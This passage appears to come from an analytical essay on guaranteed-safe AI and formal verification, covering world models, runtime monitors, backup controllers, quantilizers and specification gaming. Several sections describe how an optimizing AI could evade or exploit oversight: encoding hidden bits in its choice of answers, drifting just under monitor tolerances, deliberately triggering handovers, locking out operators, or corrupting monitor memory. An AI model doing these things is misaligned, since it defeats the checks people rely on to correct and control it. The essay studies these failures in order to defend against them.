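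Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map was 1.4 petabytes. A developer trying to predict the effects of a chatbot's misinformation wouldn't even know whose minds to model.

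Hatfield-Dodds adds in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so a machine that had to prove a DNA sequence harmless would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly which threats matter and why.

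Some of this criticism applies only to the most ambitious proposals. Omohundro replied that a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. That requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. It also rules out unlisted sequences, which include most of what a researcher might want to invent.

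Dalrymple and colleagues make a more general argument for optimism. They reason that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate for one plan, while a verifier needs one whose errors are small, or on the safe side, for every plan the system might choose.

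### What sound overapproximation can do

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a world model has to be accurate but not exact, which is the idea behind sound overapproximation. Let $R$ be the set of things the real system can do, $M$ the set of things the model allows, and $S$ the set of safe outcomes. A proof about the model establishes $M \subseteq S$. If the model is sound, $R \subseteq M$, and therefore

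$$R \subseteq M \subseteq S$$

No policy can then exploit the model, because the model includes everything the real system does. But a larger $M$ is harder to fit inside $S$. Suppose a tank starts at 40 degrees and must stay below 50. The heater can run for any whole number of minutes, and the real heating rate is 2.5 degrees a minute.

| Heating rate in the model, degrees per minute | Longest heating time with a safety proof | What happens in the real tank |
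|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 4 minutes | Reaches 50 degrees and violates the limit |
| Anything from 1 to 3 | 3 minutes | Reaches 47.5 degrees |
| Anything from 0 to 10 | None | The heater stays off |

The first model is closer to the truth than the third, but only the second is both sound and useful.

Ammann applies this idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. Nobody would have to simulate a whole body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that doing it is too hard at present.

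Such a check is sound only if it covers every route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could also do harm by inserting DNA directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which doesn't require a virus that can enter cells by itself. A search for harmful sequences that pass the check would concentrate on the routes the check left out. Better provers won't supply missing facts about biology, though AI systems may help researchers find them.

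People are even harder to model. A model that lets people do anything is sound, and for some specifications that is enough. For example, a machine can be unable to make an unlisted DNA sequence no matter who asks or how persuasively. But a specification like "nobody comes to harm" can't hold if people may do anything, so the model would have to exclude some human behaviour. An AI system that can influence people may be able to cause the very behaviour that the model excludes. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or even specify that a system mustn't exploit it.

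Ammann's proposal does limit one way a system could influence people, by hiding a message in its choice of answer. A system that can choose among 1,024 acceptable schedules can encode 10 bits in its choice. If it must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. A sorted list can meet this requirement, but a sorting program can't, because many different programs sort correctly. In such cases Ammann would limit the number of bits instead.

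### Short horizons and backups

Ammann also suggests shortening the period each proof covers. A system would run for a limited time and then stop or switch to a safe mode unless it had a new proof. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, a ten-step proof gives at least 99.9%. But a hundred such proofs in a row cover 1,000 steps, and multiplying their guarantees gives 90% again. The gain comes from measuring the real state at each renewal, which keeps small errors from building up and lets people or a backup system correct a problem before it becomes serious. Renewing the proof every few minutes won't prevent harm that appears only months later.

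The black-box simplex architecture uses short horizons in this way. It pairs an advanced controller, which can be an unverified neural network, with a simple baseline controller. The proof only has to show that the baseline controller can always recover. Suppose the tank's temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute, and by at most another 3 degrees after the baseline controller switches the heater off. The baseline controller can then keep the tank below 50 as long as it takes over below 47. The advanced controller may therefore act for another minute only if the temperature is below 44. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

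This proof holds however the advanced controller works and whatever it is trying to achieve, but it depends on the two 3-degree limits and the thermometer being right. To guard against errors in such assumptions, Ammann would add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and hands over to the backup if they disagree. The backup has to suit the situation, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

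In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds said runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had ...", and called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". Hatfield-Dodds also accused advocates of limiting the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. The reply described the programme as vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects had yet to report.

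The point about monitoring seems too strong. A proof shows that the system is safe if the world model is right, and a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so there is good reason to have both. But anyone who needs the monitor has accepted that the guarantee is conditional, so "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for the whole system.

The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because the limits Ammann puts on the approach support it. Ammann considers the approach best for domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. It is also meant only for AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable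 system might find a new physical effect like Rowhammer before people do, and no model that people had written would include it.

### Can a system exploit its monitor?

If a monitor catches a share $m$ of model errors early enough for the backup to recover, the error rate in the formula falls from $\varepsilon$ to $(1-m)\varepsilon$. With $m$ at 99%, the minimum probability of safety over 1,000 steps rises from 90% to 99.9%. This is a large gain against accidental errors. Under optimization, however, $m$ has to hold for the errors the chosen policy encounters, and a search that can find errors in the model may also find ones the monitor misses.

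A monitor can only compare quantities it measures, so one that watched only the tank's temperature would miss a dangerous rise in pressure. It also needs some tolerance, since measurements are never exact. If a policy's effects differ from the prediction by slightly less than the tolerance at every step, the monitor won't raise an alarm, even if the differences add up to something dangerous. Also comparing running totals would catch this for measured quantities. If the monitor relies on the same world model as the proof to decide which states are recoverable, one error in the model can defeat both, just as a shared fault can defeat two of Lean's kernels.

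A system might also set off the monitor deliberately. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents discovered that if they left the area where they had control, the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought well enough to increase their reward. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. This happened in a training environment, not with a safety monitor, but a monitor that hands over to a backup gives an optimizer the same kind of opportunity.

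If the backup is safe from every state in which it can take over, a deliberate handover reduces performance but not safety. But the backup has assumptions of its own. A car's backup controller might need an empty lane to stop, and the main controller could trigger the handover when there isn't one. The proof of recoverability therefore has to cover every condition the backup needs. The monitor should also run on separate hardware, because otherwise the system it monitors could use an attack like Rowhammer to change the monitor's memory.

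## Does moving the pressure cancel the gain?

A system that can't exploit unchecked inputs can still look for faults in the specification, the world model or the proof checker. But the displacement argument also requires that closing one route leave the total risk about the same, and the existence of other routes doesn't establish that.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose a bad result gets through only if the generating system finds a fault it can use. Let $i$ be the chance that it finds one among the unchecked inputs, $s$ in the specification, $m$ in the world model and $c$ in the proof checker. The total risk is at most the sum of the open routes:

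$$R_{\text{test}} \leq i + s + m \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proof}} \leq c + s + m$$

Both sums include $s$ and $m$ because tests also need a standard of correctness and an assumed environment. The expected outputs in a test table are a specification for those inputs, and people can get them wrong. A test result carries over to real use only if conditions stay similar. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a clean record over a million miles. That record may stop being a good guide if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

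If $s$ and $m$ are the same under both methods, proof is safer whenever $c$ is smaller than $i$. Say $i$ is 50%, $s$ and $m$ are 10% each, $c$ is 2%, and the four are independent. The risk is then 59.5% with tests and 20.6% with a proof. $s$ and $m$ would each have to rise to about 36% under proof to cancel the gain.

They could rise because a general rule is harder to get right than the expected outputs for five lists. For example, the five sorting tests reject the empty-list routine that the order clause accepts. A test on a real tank also includes physics that nobody thought to model. Replacing tests with a proof may therefore keep out some bad programs but let in others that the tests would have stopped. Requiring both avoids this, because a program that fails the tests is still rejected.

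The way people estimate $s$ can also make it appear to rise. A system that can pass tests by exploiting unchecked inputs has little reason to look for harder exploits, so records of tested code will contain few exploits of the specification. Once the gate requires proofs, the records will contain more. But if $s$ is the chance that the system could find a gap in the specification when it tried, the new requirement hasn't changed it.

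In one case the gain really does disappear. Suppose 1,000 programs pass their tests, and the gate then asks for proofs. Programs that exploit a specification gap are often trivial, so assume that the system can prove all of those, but only some of the honest programs:

| | Pass the tests | Also proved, weak prover | Also proved, strong prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Exploit unchecked inputs | 90 | 0 | 0 |
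| Exploit the specification gap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that are bad | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |

With the weak prover, the gate lets through a tenth as many bad programs, but the chance that a randomly chosen accepted program is bad stays the same as before. A prover this weak is plausible, since the models that Amrollahi and colleagues tested proved only 2% to 26% of the functions that had passed their tests. A stronger prover lowers that chance by getting more honest programs accepted.

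There is evidence that proof reduces the total number of accidental errors. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs that people have found in CompCert, none of which were in the verified parts. Two were in the front end's rules, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. If proof only moved errors elsewhere, CompCert would have about as many as other compilers. The review's claim that it has "many orders of magnitude" fewer seems too strong, since the counts from Yang and colleagues' study suggest a factor closer to ten.

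The gain can also be small where testing was already good. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, and attributes this to Rust's existing tests. The effort did find missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation. So $i$ was probably already low for accidental errors, and the proofs matter more against someone who searches for inputs the tests left out.

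### One line to read, 13 million to check

Some supporters of proof expect the remaining routes to be easier to close, because people can write down the assumptions and audit them. One example is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. At five seconds a line, a person would need about nine years of full-time work to read the proof, but they can read the statement in a minute because it uses only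 whole numbers, addition, powers and comparisons.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already working on a formal proof of the theorem, compiled the code and ran Comparator on it, neither of which required anyone to understand the argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that the code passed. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

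Someone who wants to use an intermediate result has more to read than someone who needs only the final theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers behind it. The papers define a "modular" curve by its geometry, whereas the Lean code requires a matching list of coefficients, and Asher's audit didn't find a theorem in the code that connects the two. None of the differences was a mathematical error. They don't affect the final theorem, because the kernel checks every step that leads to it and the theorem's statement doesn't mention modular curves.

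Specifying harm to people is at the other extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They could also use a measurable proxy, but a strong optimizer may satisfy it while doing harm of another kind. A full specification would have to define injury, cause and the period over which effects count, and the generating system could exploit a mistake in any of them.

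Length matters because a system needs only one gap. Suppose each definition or assumption has, independently, a 1% chance of containing a fault that the system can exploit:

| Definitions and assumptions | Chance of at least one exploitable fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

To keep the total near 5% with 1,000 assumptions, reviewers would have to reduce the chance of error in each one to about 0.005%, which is hard. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) quotes an earlier remark that writing specifications "can be as error-prone as writing programs". The case for auditing what remains is therefore strong for short specifications built from well-understood terms and weak for long ones.

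### Do people trust proofs too much?

If people look less hard for faults once they have a proof, the proof itself raises $s$ and $m$. There is some evidence of misplaced trust among ordinary users. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) found that users didn't know what formal verification was, and that some equated it with security. A proof that a password manager always returns the password it stored wouldn't show that nobody can steal that password. The study advises developers to describe specific consequences of their proofs without overstating them.

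Users who can check the meaning of a proof seem more careful. In *LeanSide* (2026), students worked with a system that translated their written proofs into formal ones and checked them. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted it became more confident only as they confirmed that each formal step meant what they had intended. But these students knew what each step was supposed to mean, and a manager who receives an AI-written program with a certificate usually doesn't.

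Experts can be complacent too. *Verifying Verified Code* re-examined code that other engineers had verified and found significant bugs in the specifications. It recommended code review and a tool that reports which lines of a specification run. Some bugs lasted for years even after that tool had reported failures.

In the libcrux dispute, Kobeissi, whose employer published the criticism, reports that one bug in the library's unverified code caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan lists what users of the company's verified code must trust, including the proof framework, the compilers and any unverified code, but the list helps only those who read it.

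This evidence shows that people misunderstand proofs and miss faults in specifications, but not that they would have found more of those faults without a proof. The displacement argument depends on that second claim. The engineers behind seL4 still test the code they have proved correct, so a proof doesn't inevitably make people complacent.

### Reducing the pressure

Developers can also limit how hard a system searches for gaps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the danger to a check depends on the system's ability and incentive to exploit it. The incentive is strongest when the check supplies the training reward, as Lean did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It is weaker for a final check that plays no part in training, though some of that incentive returns if developers use the result to stop or adjust a training run. Developers could therefore train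 against one specification and keep an independently written one for the final decision.

Stopping the search early is difficult. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a fixed limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that waiting until the score levels off won't work, because real quality may begin to fall while the score is still rising. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reducing the pressure does not repair a reward that was already unreliable.

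Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they rule out any with no maximum. A controller told to keep a tank below 50 degrees gains nothing by cooling it further, just as the system in the advertising example gained nothing beyond its limit.

Some pressure remains if the system maximizes the probability of success. It can then go from 99.9% to 99.99% by locking out operators who might turn up the heater, and there is always room to raise the probability further. A threshold fixes this. If the specification requires at least 99.9% according to the world model, a proof of 99.9% fully satisfies it.

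**Proofs that the answer is unique.** Ammann's requirement against hidden messages can also limit the search. It demands a proof that the answer $y$ meets the specification for the input $x$ and that nothing else does:

$$S(x,y) \;\wedge\; \forall z\,\bigl(S(x,z) \Rightarrow z = y\bigr)$$

Every candidate that passes is the same answer, however many the system searches. Requiring a proof of uniqueness can also expose a gap in the specification. With only the order clause, both [ ] and [0, 0, 0] are acceptable outputs for [5, 2, 5], so the proof fails and someone will probably notice the missing clause.

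A specification can allow only one answer, and that answer can still be wrong. This happened with the rounding formula in libcrux, and a proof of uniqueness would have succeeded. The proof is another weak point, since one answer can have many proofs and a system could hide a message in its choice among them. The gate should check the proof by machine and pass on only the answer.

If a task has many acceptable answers, people could add a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first of the cheapest delivery schedules. But the system would then have to prove that no schedule is cheaper and that no equally cheap one comes earlier alphabetically, which can be far harder than finding a good schedule.

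Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a system that optimizes only up to a point. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, using the same weights. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches full optimization.

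A quantilizer can't choose any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If each action $a$ has a hidden cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q} \times \text{the expected cost of the base distribution}$$

where $P(a)$ is the base probability. Choosing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much as imitation, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The bound holds however badly the score misjudges the actions.

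Applied to programs that pass a check, this removes the effect of a longer search. Let one passing program in a million be bad, and suppose in the worst case that bad programs always get the best scores:

| Passing programs generated | Take the best score | Pick at random from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | At most 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | At most 0.01% |

Proof and quantilizing work well together. Proof removes programs that violate the specification, and the random choice limits how much the search favours programs that exploit the specification's gaps.

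The bound depends on the base distribution. If 1% of passing programs are bad, the top 1% could all be bad, so choosing from it guarantees nothing. *Embedded Agency* asks how to estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. Repetition also weakens the bound. If a harmful plan takes three particular steps and the system quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$, the plan can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans instead limits the factor to 100.

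Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, including a pinball game in which a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball. The quantilizers beat full optimization on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only on the task where the agent had to learn to hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, but the hopping task did not.

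Some simpler ways to soften optimization lack this protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent in a world where a few states give falsely high rewards. Picking at random among the high-reward states keeps the average loss near zero when false states are rare, but common methods that only add randomness to an optimizer have no comparable bound. Developers of language models often penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour. *When to use quantilization* objects that an agent maximizing a score combined with such a penalty still tends to settle on a single action, whose hidden harm could be unlimited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that these penalties don't prevent failure when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors aren't especially rare.

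A quantilizer also needs someone trustworthy to run it. A gate that receives one program and one proof can't check how the system chose them, so a hostile system could apply any amount of search. Developers who control the sampling can limit the pressure from their own search, but if the model deliberately plants faults, the base distribution contains them before any search begins.

### Aiming tests at a proof's assumptions

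If a proof covers the inputs, testers can spend their time testing the proof's assumptions. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) observes that any attack on a proven system must contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses, and calls this a good heuristic for attackers. Testers can use it too. For the tank, they would try to make the temperature rise faster than the 3 degrees a minute that the proof assumes, for example by running the pump at full speed with the valve shut.

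Such tests are also easy to interpret. A failed test usually means the program is at fault, but if the program has been proved, the fault must lie in the specification, the world model, the checker or the test. Each failure of a proved program therefore points to a gap that could affect other programs.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a systematic way to do this for a system whose servers must agree with one another. In trace validation, engineers record what the running system does and check whether the formal specification allows it. They found safety violations that existed only in the specification, and bugs in the code that verifying the specification could not have revealed. The CompCert review also recommends comparing the compiler's description of assembly language with what real processors do, since that is where most of its remaining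 bugs were.

Deliberately wrong programs can test the prover as well as the specification. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes how a programmer verified SimpleMultiSig, a program in which a bug would have been very costly. The programmer worried about mistakes in the long specification and in the even more complicated prover, so they wrote 32 faulty versions of the program and checked that the prover failed to verify each one. If it had accepted any of them, there would have been a fault in the specification or the prover.

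An audit of the specification and world model stays useful for longer than ordinary testing, which has to start again with each new program. An AI system might rewrite a controller every day while the specification and world model stay the same for years, so the audit applies to every version. But every generating system is then checked against the same specification and world model for years, and one that finds a gap can exploit it in each new version until somebody notices.
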